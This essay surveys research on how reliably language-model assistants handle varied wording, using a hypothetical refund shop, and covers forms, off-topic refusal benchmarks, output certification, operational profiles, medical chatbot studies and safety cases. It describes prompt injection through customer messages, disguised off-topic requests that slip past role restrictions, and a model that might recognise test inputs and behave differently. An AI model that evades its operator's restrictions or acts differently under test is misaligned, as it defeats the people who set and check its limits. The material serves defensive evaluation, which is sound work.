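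The form made no detectable difference to test scores or lab work, though with so few students the study could have missed a modest effect. In the second session, students with the form made clearer requests for code (p = 0.036) and wrote more of their prompts themselves. Both differences disappeared in the third session, when students no longer had the form. Even the difference in clarity is uncertain, because it wouldn't pass a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Two sessions with the form evidently didn't create a habit, so a company can't count on users to keep writing in a form's style if it later offers a chat box.

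The logged prompts also contained a lot of unplanned material. In the second session, students in the two groups typed an average of 71 characters per prompt and pasted 457. A form sets where pasted code or error messages go, but it doesn't limit what they contain.

Many students disliked the form. In the second session, 46 per cent of students with the form sent three prompts or fewer, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Afterwards, 60 per cent wanted only ChatGPT and 12 per cent wanted only the form. Some saw no benefit in it, and a few objected to filling in several sections. If a shop's customers react the same way, some will abandon the form, and the claims left in the shop's records will look more orderly than customers' needs are.

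### Rewriting free text into a standard form

The shop could have a model fill in the form for customers. The program that Xie and colleagues built does something similar, but its output is still open-ended text. A stricter design has a first model read the customer's message and choose one of the six reasons. If ordinary software confirms that the answer is on the list, a second call to the model decides the claim without receiving the message. The constraint is enforced for that second call. An instruction hidden in the message can still cause the wrong choice of reason, but it can't reach the model that decides the claim.

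The sensitivity to wording then moves to the first step. Suppose the first model classifies "cracked on arrival" as damage in 98 per cent of runs and "lid broken" in 90 per cent, and otherwise chooses "stopped working". If the second call approves 95 per cent of damage claims and 50 per cent of "stopped working" claims, the two wordings' chances of approval differ by

(0.98 − 0.90) × (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.036

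or 3.6 percentage points. The gap is small when the first model classifies consistently, or when the reasons it confuses lead to the same decision anyway. The shop can measure the first step separately by having staff classify a few hundred real messages.

It can also show customers the chosen reason and let them correct it, which adds a turn. If a customer reports both a cracked lid and a missing cable, the second model will still receive only one of the complaints, and the customer may not realise this.

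### Refusing requests outside the assistant's role

Many companies leave the text box open and tell the model to refuse anything outside its job. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources helper, each with a list of what it should and shouldn't do. Every assistant received three kinds of input:

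- Legitimate questions were within its role, and three people had checked them.
- Plain off-topic questions came from the MMLU exam.
- Disguised questions were the same exam questions, which a model had reworded to look like part of the assistant's job.

The overall score is 2AR/(A + R), where A is the acceptance rate for legitimate questions and R is the average of the two refusal rates. An assistant that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero. The table shows the English results, in per cent except for the score.

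| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 80 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77 |
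| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 54 |

All of these models have successors, so the individual scores are out of date, but the spread between them is still useful. Two of the largest commercial models nearly solved the test in 2025, while cheaper models, which a shop might well choose for a high volume of simple claims, let through many disguised questions or rejected many legitimate ones. Even a high score doesn't prove that the restriction holds, because Lei and colleagues got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding request by reworking it further.

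They conclude that reasoning before answering makes models easier to fool, but their results for the Qwen3 family are mixed. With reasoning switched on, refusals of disguised questions fell from 46 to 6 per cent for the 8B model and rose from 24 to 93 per cent for the 30B model.

A single leak can also make further leaks more likely in the same conversation. With the human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 70B at first refused 69 per cent of disguised questions and nearly all plain ones. After answering one disguised question, it refused only 3 per cent of further disguised questions and 53 per cent of plain ones. The single-call form also avoids this problem.

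Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, both short instructions that the software adds after the user's message. The first is to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 54 to 95 and hardly changed how often the model accepted legitimate questions. The second is to reduce the request to its shortest form before answering. It raised the share of disguised questions that GPT-5 refused from 63 to 75 per cent.

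For some models, the improvement came with more refusals of legitimate questions. The instruction to focus on the system prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of disguised off-topic questions from 37 to 94 per cent, but lowered its acceptance of legitimate questions from 97 to 57 per cent. Suppose 1,000 people write to the shop and 20 of them send disguised off-topic requests. Without the instruction, the assistant answers about 13 of the 20 and wrongly turns away 33 customers. With it, the assistant answers one of the 20 and turns away 426 customers. The benchmark's score falls only from 80 to 71, because it gives legitimate and off-topic questions equal weight however rare the off-topic ones are. Acceptance can be even lower in other languages. Under the same instruction, Mistral 24B accepted only 30 per cent of legitimate questions in Chinese and 19 per cent in Hindi.

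Lei and colleagues argue that it matters if a refund assistant answers an exam question, even if doing so seems harmless, because an assistant that can't recognise an obviously forbidden request is unlikely to follow subtler rules. But even a perfect filter would do little for predictability, because it would still let through legitimate claims in whatever words the customer chose.

### A limit on what comes out

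Refusal rates cover only the attacks that someone has tried. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, an algorithm intended to set a limit that holds for every possible prompt. VALID checks the reply instead of the request. It uses the main model, L, and a small guide model, G, which is trained only on text about the permitted topic and never receives the prompt.

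1. L generates a reply y to the prompt x.
2. The software calculates how probable that reply is under each model, L(y|x) and G(y).
3. It accepts the reply if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where N is the number of tokens in the reply and k is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. If the reply fails, L tries again. After T failures, the system declines to answer.

An off-topic reply fails when L finds it likely and G finds it very unlikely. The limit follows directly from the acceptance rule. To return y on a given attempt, L has to generate it, which happens with probability L(y|x), and y has to pass, which requires L(y|x) to be no more than 2^(kN) × G(y). Over T attempts, the probability of returning y is therefore at most

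T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt x doesn't appear in this expression, so the limit holds whatever the user types.

Suppose k = 3, T = 1, and L gives each token of a 20-token reply a probability of 1/2. If the reply is off-topic and G gives each token a probability of 1/1,024, the logarithm is 9 per token. That is above 3, so the software rejects the reply. The limit on the reply's probability is 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. If the reply is on-topic and G gives each token a probability of 1/4, the logarithm is 1 per token and the reply passes. The formula then gives a limit above 1, which restricts nothing. For an off-topic reply of only three tokens, the limit is 2⁹ × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in two million, so the limit is much weaker for short off-topic replies in this example.

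Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. That is one in about 315 million requests, and they suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹. However, the certificate limits the probability of each off-topic reply separately. Limiting their total probability would require summing over an astronomical number of possible replies, so they use the highest limit among the replies in a finite test set. If a million different off-topic replies each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service would produce one of them every 100 seconds on average. The true total may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't rule out one this high.

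Tighter limits mean more refusals. In a test on medical questions, with questions on other subjects as the off-topic set, the system rejected 15 per cent of acceptable answers at a limit of 10⁻⁵. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4 per cent without the check to 66.7 per cent at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰. Users with unusual but legitimate questions probably receive most of the wrongful refusals, since a guide trained on typical text will assign a low probability to answers to such questions.

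The guide checks only whether a reply sounds on-topic. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax assistant replies "Once a year", which is fine for a question about tax returns but terrible for one about how often to shower. The refund assistant has a similar problem, because "approve" and "decline" are both on-topic even when they are wrong. The shop permits only three answers, so it doesn't need VALID. A line of ordinary code can block any other answer without a guide model or a probability estimate.

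### Making the model less sensitive to wording

If the deciding model were less sensitive to wording, the shop would have less reason to restrict customers at all.

The simplest method is to average over several wordings, which improved the safety filters' scores. The extra calls add cost, and Sadrieh points out in a review of such methods that the sensitivity returns as soon as the averaging stops. Calibration is cheaper. The developer puts a meaningless entry such as "N/A" in the slot, measures how strongly the model still favours each answer, and corrects for that preference. *Beyond Magic Words* (2026) proposes searching for a prompt that keeps working when paraphrased, instead of the one that scores highest in its exact wording.

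Training changes the model itself. In the experiments on four Llama and Qwen models described earlier, Sadrieh compared several ways of training on many templates. The simplest just mixes them. Consistency training adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ × D

D is the average difference between the model's answer probabilities under each pair of templates, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A third method, contrastive training, pushes the model's hidden states for different wordings of the same case closer together.

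Simple mixing did at least as well as the more elaborate methods in most comparisons. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) reports the largest gains for small models. Llama 3.2 1B's score under its worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1, when each training batch used a single template and the templates rotated between batches. But several methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score under its worst template. For every model and method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 per cent of the average score.

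Consistency training worked mainly on its training distribution. On new cases from familiar tasks and templates, it gave both Llama models the lowest D of any method. On unseen tasks and templates, that advantage disappeared, and Llama 3.2 1B had a higher D than after any other training on several templates. Sadrieh found that it gave Llama 3.1 8B the best results of all the methods on the unseen tasks, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on one template. A shop that trained a model this way might get steadier refund decisions, but it would have to test the model again before using it for warranty claims.

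Sadrieh traces part of the difficulty to conflicts between templates during training. For 57 per cent of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates produced changes in opposite directions. For each parameter, Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, keeps the direction with the greater total weight and discards changes in the other direction. For the two small models, it roughly halved the variance between templates on individual cases, which comes largely from template-case interaction. This advantage disappeared on the two 8B models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters.

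On six difficult questions, Llama 3.2 1B's answers were split about evenly between right and wrong after ordinary training on mixed templates. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of the six, but one of those four answers was wrong.

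## What happens when real use differs from tested use

Templates, filters and training change how an assistant handles a given claim, but its failure rate also depends on which claims customers submit. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this point from conventional software engineering. Two people can run the same program, and one may often enter inputs that trigger a fault while the other almost never does.

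The operational profile turns this into a formula. Let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and F(x) the probability that the assistant fails on it. Then

failure probability = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × F(x)

In Zhao's simplest version, the program is deterministic, so F(x) is either 0 or 1. For a model whose answers vary between runs, F(x) can be anything in between.

Suppose the refund assistant fails on 1 per cent of damage claims and 10 per cent of warranty claims. If 90 per cent of claims are for damage and the rest are under warranty, it fails on 1.9 per cent of all claims. If the shop starts selling more electronics and warranty claims grow to half of the total, the failure rate rises to 5.5 per cent, even though the model and the template are the same.

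The formula also explains why a count of known faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, testers who find 100 strange messages that break the refund assistant have found problems worth fixing, but they can't say how often it will fail unless they also know how often customers send such messages.

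### One model, several failure rates

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). Their method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing, under a stated operational profile.

In their tests, GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9 per cent of questions on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2 per cent on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 and 84.0 per cent. The table applies the formula to three mixes of these questions, chosen as illustrations rather than measured from how people use the models. The third column assumes that failures are independent.

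| Mix of questions | GPT-4o: failure rate | GPT-4o: chance of ten correct answers in a row | Claude Sonnet 4.5: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% BoolQ, 5% RACE-H | 10.9% | 32% | 10.3% |
| 50% BoolQ, 50% RACE-H | 27.0% | 4% | 13.0% |
| 10% BoolQ, 90% RACE-H | 41.2% | 0.5% | 15.4% |

A buyer would see little difference between the two models with the first mix. With the second, GPT-4o fails twice as often. The mix matters more for GPT-4o because its two scores are further apart than Claude's. A buyer who knows only that harder questions will make up between 5 and 35 per cent of use can expect a failure rate of 10.9 to 21.6 per cent from GPT-4o and 10.3 to 12.1 per cent from Claude.

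GPT-4o's low score on RACE-H is odd, however. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0 per cent on the same test, yet the paper's description of its charts ranks GPT-4o higher. An error in marking or reporting could explain the discrepancy. The arithmetic works for any model with uneven scores, but these figures are weak evidence that GPT-4o reads badly.

HIP-LLM also accounts for what the assessor believed before the test. The assessor states a range of prior beliefs, and the method returns a range of estimates. In a simplified version, suppose the shop's staff expect the assistant to be right on 80 to 90 per cent of claims, and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 test results. If the assistant then gets 95 of 100 test claims right, the estimate lies between 87.5 and 93.8 per cent, depending on the prior belief. If it gets 9,500 of 10,000 right, the range narrows to between 94.9 and 95.0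 per cent.

Running more tests makes prior beliefs almost irrelevant to the estimate, but it can't correct a wrong mix of claims. The error a wrong mix causes varies from case to case. In a simulation with a known true reliability, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues drew 19,000 test results and estimated reliability using both the true mix and a wrong one. A simple estimator was off by 0.7 percentage points with the true mix and by 0.5 with the wrong one, presumably because the two mixes happened to produce similar averages.

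### The mix of wordings within one claim

An operational profile for the refund shop would probably list kinds of claim, not every sentence a customer might type. Zhao therefore adds a second distribution, K(x | d), which gives the probability that a customer with request d expresses it as input x. The failure probability becomes

sum over requests d of P(d) × [sum over wordings x of K(x | d) × F(x)]

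In the kettle example from the discussion of variance, the assistant gets the claim wrong 10 per cent of the time when customers ask for "my money back" and 50 per cent of the time when they ask to "reverse the charge". If 80 per cent of customers use the first wording and the rest use the second, the overall error rate is 18 per cent. If only 30 per cent use the first, it is 38 per cent.

Testing a single wording in effect treats K as 1 for that wording. An enforced template makes this true for the fixed part of the prompt, but if the constraint is only assumed, K depends on how customers write. Zhao points out that generating paraphrases is not enough to estimate K, because someone also has to establish that real users write that way, and how often. Most of the rewording experiments described earlier measured how far accuracy can move, not how often customers would use the wordings that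 lower it.

### What an error-free test can prove

The limit of roughly 3/n given earlier for a single menu entry also applies to a whole assistant if testers draw n claims independently from the operational profile. An assistant that fails with probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 per cent. For 3,000 tests without a failure, that bound is 0.1 per cent.

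In Zhao's example, a company wants to show that, for a specified group of customers, the upper 95 per cent bound on serious failures per billing conversation is below 2.5 per cent. By the same formula, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough. If the company allows one failure, it needs 188. It has to choose between these plans before testing. If it instead starts with 119 conversations and adds 69 more when it sees exactly one failure, an assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 2.5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of passing instead of 5.

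These bounds cover only the kind of traffic that the testers sampled. Suppose 1 per cent of the shop's claims fall outside the tested pattern, perhaps because customers paste in long letters, and nobody knows how the assistant handles them. In the worst case it fails on all of them, so the overall bound is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.1%

The untested 1 per cent contributes ten times as much to the bound as the other 99 per cent. Raising the number of ordinary tests from 3,000 to 30,000 lowers the bound only to 1.01 per cent, and more ordinary tests cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

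Testing the unusual claims is far more effective. If the shop draws 300 of them at random and the assistant gets them all right, the failure rate on unusual claims is below 1 per cent, and the overall bound falls to 0.11 per cent. Because this combines two 95 per cent bounds, the overall bound is only guaranteed to have at least 90 per cent confidence. The shop could also send unusual claims to staff, so that only those the filter misses would count towards the assistant's failure rate.

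The worst case may be far too pessimistic. If the assistant fails on a tenth of the unusual claims, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But a shop that uses this lower figure without testing such claims is relying on judgement and should say so.

The 1 per cent is an estimate. If staff read 3,000 real claims and find 30 outside the pattern, the true share could be as high as 1.4 per cent, again with 95 per cent confidence. The overall bound then rises to about 1.5 per cent.

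### Why reweighting can't fill a gap

Testers often want a test to include a larger share of difficult claims than customers submit. This doesn't have to distort the estimate because, as Zhao notes, testers can weight each result by how common that kind of claim is in use relative to the test.

Suppose the shop tests 500 damage claims and 500 warranty claims, and the assistant fails on 5 and 50 of them. The raw failure rate is 5.5 per cent. In use, 90 per cent of claims concern damage, so each damage result gets a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each warranty result gets 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The corrected rate is

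(5 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 1.9%

Suppose the shop discovers that another 2 per cent of customers are returning gifts that someone else bought, and the test contained no such claims. Their weight would be 0.02/0, which is undefined, and there is no test result to multiply by it. Increasing the other weights to fill the gap would assume that gift claims fail as often as the rest. The true overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.9 per cent, if no gift claims fail, to 3.9 per cent, if they all do.

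Having a few tests is only slightly better than having none. If 5 of the 1,000 test claims had involved gifts, each would have had a weight of 4, and a single failure would have changed the estimate by 0.4 percentage points.

Weights also correct only for the categories that testers record. If every damage claim in the test is one tidy sentence, reweighting damage and warranty claims won't show how the model responds when an angry customer writes three paragraphs.

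### Ten runs of one case are not ten tests

The bounds also assume that each test provides new information. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *More Agents, More Reliable?* with a system that reads chemical hazard statements from European Chemicals Agency pages. They ran each of three models ten times on each of nine substances and obtained 267 usable results.

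Repeated runs mostly produced the same answer. Qwen2.5-VL 3B failed 30 times, on all ten runs of three substances. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed seven times, always on the same substance. GPT-5 mini never failed in 90 runs. Treating those 90 runs as independent tests gives an upper bound of 3.3 per cent for its failure rate, but treating them as nine tests gives 28 per cent. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size for all three models together between 9 and 267. They also chose the substances by hand, so even the 28 per cent bound might not hold for other chemicals.

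In this study, the small number of cases mattered more than uncertainty about the mix of substances. When Tunctürk and colleagues fixed the share of substances with a single hazard statement at 20 per cent, the range of failure rates for a majority vote of the three models was 2.6 percentage points wide. Letting that share vary from 5 to 35 per cent widened the range to 3.8 points. Counting substances instead of runs widened it to about 36 points.

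### Medical advice with and without people

All these calculations depend on knowing what people actually send, and a medical experiment suggests that testers can misjudge this badly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well three models performed alone with how well people performed when using them.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones or pneumonia, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that a sensible answer might mention. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two scenarios. Some chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for as long as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly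 search engines and trusted health websites. Each group provided 600 answers.

When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

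The chat logs help locate the loss because they show how often a model named a relevant condition at any point in the conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while chatting with a user | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

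Out of every 100 cases, the models could have named a relevant condition in about 95. They named one in about 69 conversations, and at most 34 final answers contained one. The first drop, of 26, came from what people typed and how the models responded. The second drop, of at least 34, came after the model had already named a relevant condition.

Incomplete messages contributed to the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of these, the user mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's likely answers. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail.

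Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Either the small difference in wording or chance could have caused the different advice, and only repeated runs of both messages would show which.

Users and models both contributed to the second drop. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so users chose only slightly better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions.

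A form with a field for every important symptom might therefore have reduced the first drop but would have done little about the second. Replacing the list of possible conditions with a single recommended action would have spared users the choice. However, the models recommended the wrong action in 44 per cent of cases even with complete information, so the advice might have been more consistent but often wrong.

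### Neither exams nor simulated patients predicted the failures

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without users would have revealed the problem. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For every combination of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the rate at which its users named a relevant condition. In several cases, the model scored above 80 per cent while its users' success rate was below 20 per cent.

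The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to play a patient with no medical knowledge. Over 300 simulated conversations, these patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right action 57.3 per cent of the time, well above the results for people. When the simulated patients chose the right action ten percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so only two to three points more often. The two groups' results for naming conditions showed no relationship.

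The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. A developer who relied on them would have seen highly repeatable results, because the simulation left out the variety in what people say and do.

Participants in the study acted out symptoms they did not have, so they may have been less careful or less anxious than real patients. The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

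In another medical study, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that this study forced the model to choose a lettered option and prevented it from asking questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, with 1,275 exam-style trials and 850 trials using messages in the style of a patient. Constrained tests can err in either direction. The tidy format in Bean's study made the models look better than they were in use, while an answer format that forbids questions could make them look worse.

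*SymptomAI* (2026) tests a possible remedy for the first drop. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom conversation. The hypothesis was that a model instructed to ask follow-up questions would include the right diagnosis among its top five more often than a model that let the user lead. The outcome is the quality of the model's diagnoses, so the study does not measure the second drop. Neither study repeats the comparison between models alone and people using them.

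### Conversations and changing habits

An operational profile is harder to define for a chat, because the assistant's replies affect what customers write next. If the shop replaces its model and tests the new one on saved conversations, each customer's second message still answers the old model. It may include a photograph that the new model never requested, or omit a date that the new model did request. Replaying saved messages works for a form that calls the model once, but testing a chat requires people to hold new conversations.

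HIP-LLM avoids the problem by assuming that every task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues examined what happens without a reset by asking BoolQ questions in one continuous session, where the retained text reached about 201 kilobytes after 299 questions. They then assumed accuracies of 94.0 and 94.5 per cent, instead of 91.5, to represent the influence of earlier questions. The exercise shows how such a change in accuracy would affect the formula's result, but not how a long conversation changes a model's answers.

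Zhao suggests treating the whole conversation as the unit of assessment, which requires a decision about how to count conversations that customers abandon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers give up, and the assistant fails 18 of the other 900. Leaving out the abandoned conversations gives a failure rate of 2 per cent. If half of the customers who gave up did so because the assistant was no help, counting those conversations as failures raises the rate to 6.8 per cent.

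People also adjust to the system. One participant in Bean's study withheld information and later used it to check the model's suggestions, and others steered the conversation back after the model made a mistake. In the robotics course described earlier, students wrote clearer requests while they had a form, but the improvement didn't last after the form was removed. An operational profile that the shop measured with one interface or model may therefore be out of date soon after the shop introduces another. Zhao recommends dating each profile and stating which changes should trigger a new assessment.

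### Training on a single template

A mismatch between tested and real wording matters more when a model responds to the wording of a request and not just its meaning. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, could make this more likely. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model on 5,000 past claims, all in the same template. The model could learn to judge refund claims in general, or only those that begin with the template's words. Either way, it would answer every training example correctly, so the training wouldn't favour the first outcome over the second.

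Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a stated probability distribution, always with the same prompt template. They then tested the models on the original prompt and three variations. One put the distribution's parameters in JSON, one began with an irrelevant sentence about the weather, and one phrased the instruction as a question. They measured the gap between each model's token probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

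After training, rewording the prompt made almost no difference for the largest models. The gap for Qwen3 14B varied by 1.53 across the four prompts before training, and by 0.03 or less afterward with either training method. All 12 models did better with their worst prompt after training than with their best prompt before. The smallest Qwen models remained more sensitive to wording. With one method, the gap for Qwen3 1.7B was 1.10 on the JSON version and between 0.53 and 0.73 on the others, although the uncertainty around the 1.10 figure is large. Sadrieh's experiments fit this pattern, since small models gained most from training on several templates.

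This is good evidence that training on one template doesn't always produce a model that depends on it. But the task was narrow, and the variations kept most of the original words. The figures are also averages over 18 requests, so a prompt could have helped on some requests and hurt on others without changing the average.

The same training did more damage on other tasks. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 62 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent, depending on the method, while Qwen3 14B's rose slightly from 86 per cent. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have led some models to write less when they needed to reason. If a shop fine-tuned a model on its refund template, the model might handle reworded claims well but no longer be able to calculate a partial refund.

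### When test inputs look like tests

A model may also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios to prevent this. Tunctürk and colleagues could not rule it out, because the hazard classifications of substances such as ethanol and nicotine are public. They prompted the models to read the page and not to use general chemical knowledge, but could not enforce that instruction.

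A model might recognise a test by its format and behave differently, even if the questions are new. Standard wording would make tests easier to recognise. If the same instruction comes before every test question and no customer sends it, the model could use it to tell every test from real use. Three thousand error-free tests would then bound the failure rate only for inputs that look like tests, and 100 per cent of real traffic would be untested instead of 1 per cent.

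An enforced template helps here because the shop can test the assistant with the exact fixed text it uses for customers. The slots still need realistic content. If the order number is 12345 and the customer is called Test User, a model could easily distinguish the test from the claims it normally receives. The safest source of test material is therefore the saved context of real claims, with personal details replaced by plausible ones.

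## Safety cases that assume a fixed pattern of use

Suppose the refund shop has tested its form on realistic claims and found few errors. Before the assistant decides claims without staff, someone has to argue that those results are good enough for this use. Engineers usually make this argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition that requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including car-making and healthcare, have since adopted them.

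By that definition, every safety case assumes something about how the model will be used. Cases differ in how explicitly they state the assumption and how well they support it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the system and its setting, and the objectives set how safe is safe enough. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain how the remaining parts fit together. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that leads from the facts to the claim. For the refund form, these might be:

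- Claim: the assistant will decide fewer than 0.5 per cent of claims wrongly.
- Evidence: it decided 3 of 3,000 test claims wrongly.
- Argument: the test claims resemble the claims customers will send, so the error rate in the test is a guide to the error rate in use.

The assumption about use appears in both the scope and the argument. If the shop writes down only the claim and the evidence, a reader may not notice the assumption. Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of a published safety case template, which places evidence under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

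### The full argument for the refund form

Written out in full, the shop's argument for the next three months needs five premises:

1. Every input to the model consists of version 12 of the template, a real order number, a written reason of up to 300 characters, the order record, and passages from the current returns policy.
2. The 3,000 test claims are a random sample of the inputs that customers will send.
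3. The assistant decided three of them wrongly, so its error rate on such inputs is below 0.26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.
4. The model, the template, the documents, the software and the mix of claims will stay as they were in the test.
5. The assistant can harm a customer only by deciding a claim wrongly.

If all five hold, the assistant will harm fewer than 0.5 per cent of the customers whose claims it decides. The gap between 0.26 and 0.5 leaves room for some inputs from outside the tested set. Let u be their share, and assume the worst, that the assistant fails on all of them. The claim then holds if

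0.26% × (1 − u) + 100% × u < 0.5%

which requires u to be below about 0.24 per cent, or 24 claims in 10,000. In the earlier example, where an untested 1 per cent of claims raised the bound from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, no amount of ordinary testing could have met this target.

The premise that inputs are limited fails if the server checks order numbers entered on the website but not those entered in the mobile app, or if the search retrieves last year's returns policy. The shop can check for these problems by sending forbidden inputs through every route to confirm that the server rejects them, and by having software compare each saved context with the specification.

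Two premises may also refer to different sets of inputs. The server can enforce a limit of 300 characters, which still allows a shopping list or a poem, but the test sample contains almost nothing except complaints about products. The argument works only if the enforced set matches the tested set. If the shop instead relies on customers to write sensible reasons, it has to measure how often they do. To show that u is below 0.24 per cent, staff would need to read about 1,250 randomly chosen inputs and find none outside the tested pattern. As before, combining two 95 per cent limits leaves at least 90 per cent confidence in the conclusion.

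The test claims can never represent future claims exactly, so treating them as representative is a simplification. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends searching a safety case for such simplifications and asking whether each is "true enough" for the decision. The shop could check this one against its records by using the claims from one quarter to estimate the error rate in the next. If past estimates missed by 0.1 percentage points, the margin covers the difference. If the error rate triples after Christmas, when people return gifts, the shop needs a separate test for January.

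Random samples also leave gaps between the tested inputs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines the operational profile with evidence of robustness, meaning how a model handles small variations on an input. It expresses reliability as the probability of misclassification per random input. Its case studies involve underwater and ground vehicles, and a small change is easier to define for sensor readings than for sentences. Still, the shop could reword each of a few hundred test claims in several ways and check whether correct decisions stay correct. None of these statistics cover people who deliberately search for inputs that make the assistant fail.

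The count of three errors depends on the people who did the marking. If staff see the assistant's decision before making their own, they may agree with it too readily. If they miss one wrong decision in three, the limit on the true error rate rises from 0.26 to 0.39 per cent, which uses up more than half of the margin. Two members of staff could decide each claim independently, without seeing the assistant's answer. The shop should also keep some claims in reserve, because if developers change the template to fix the three errors and then rerun the same 3,000 claims, a perfect score would be weak evidence of how the assistant handles new ones.

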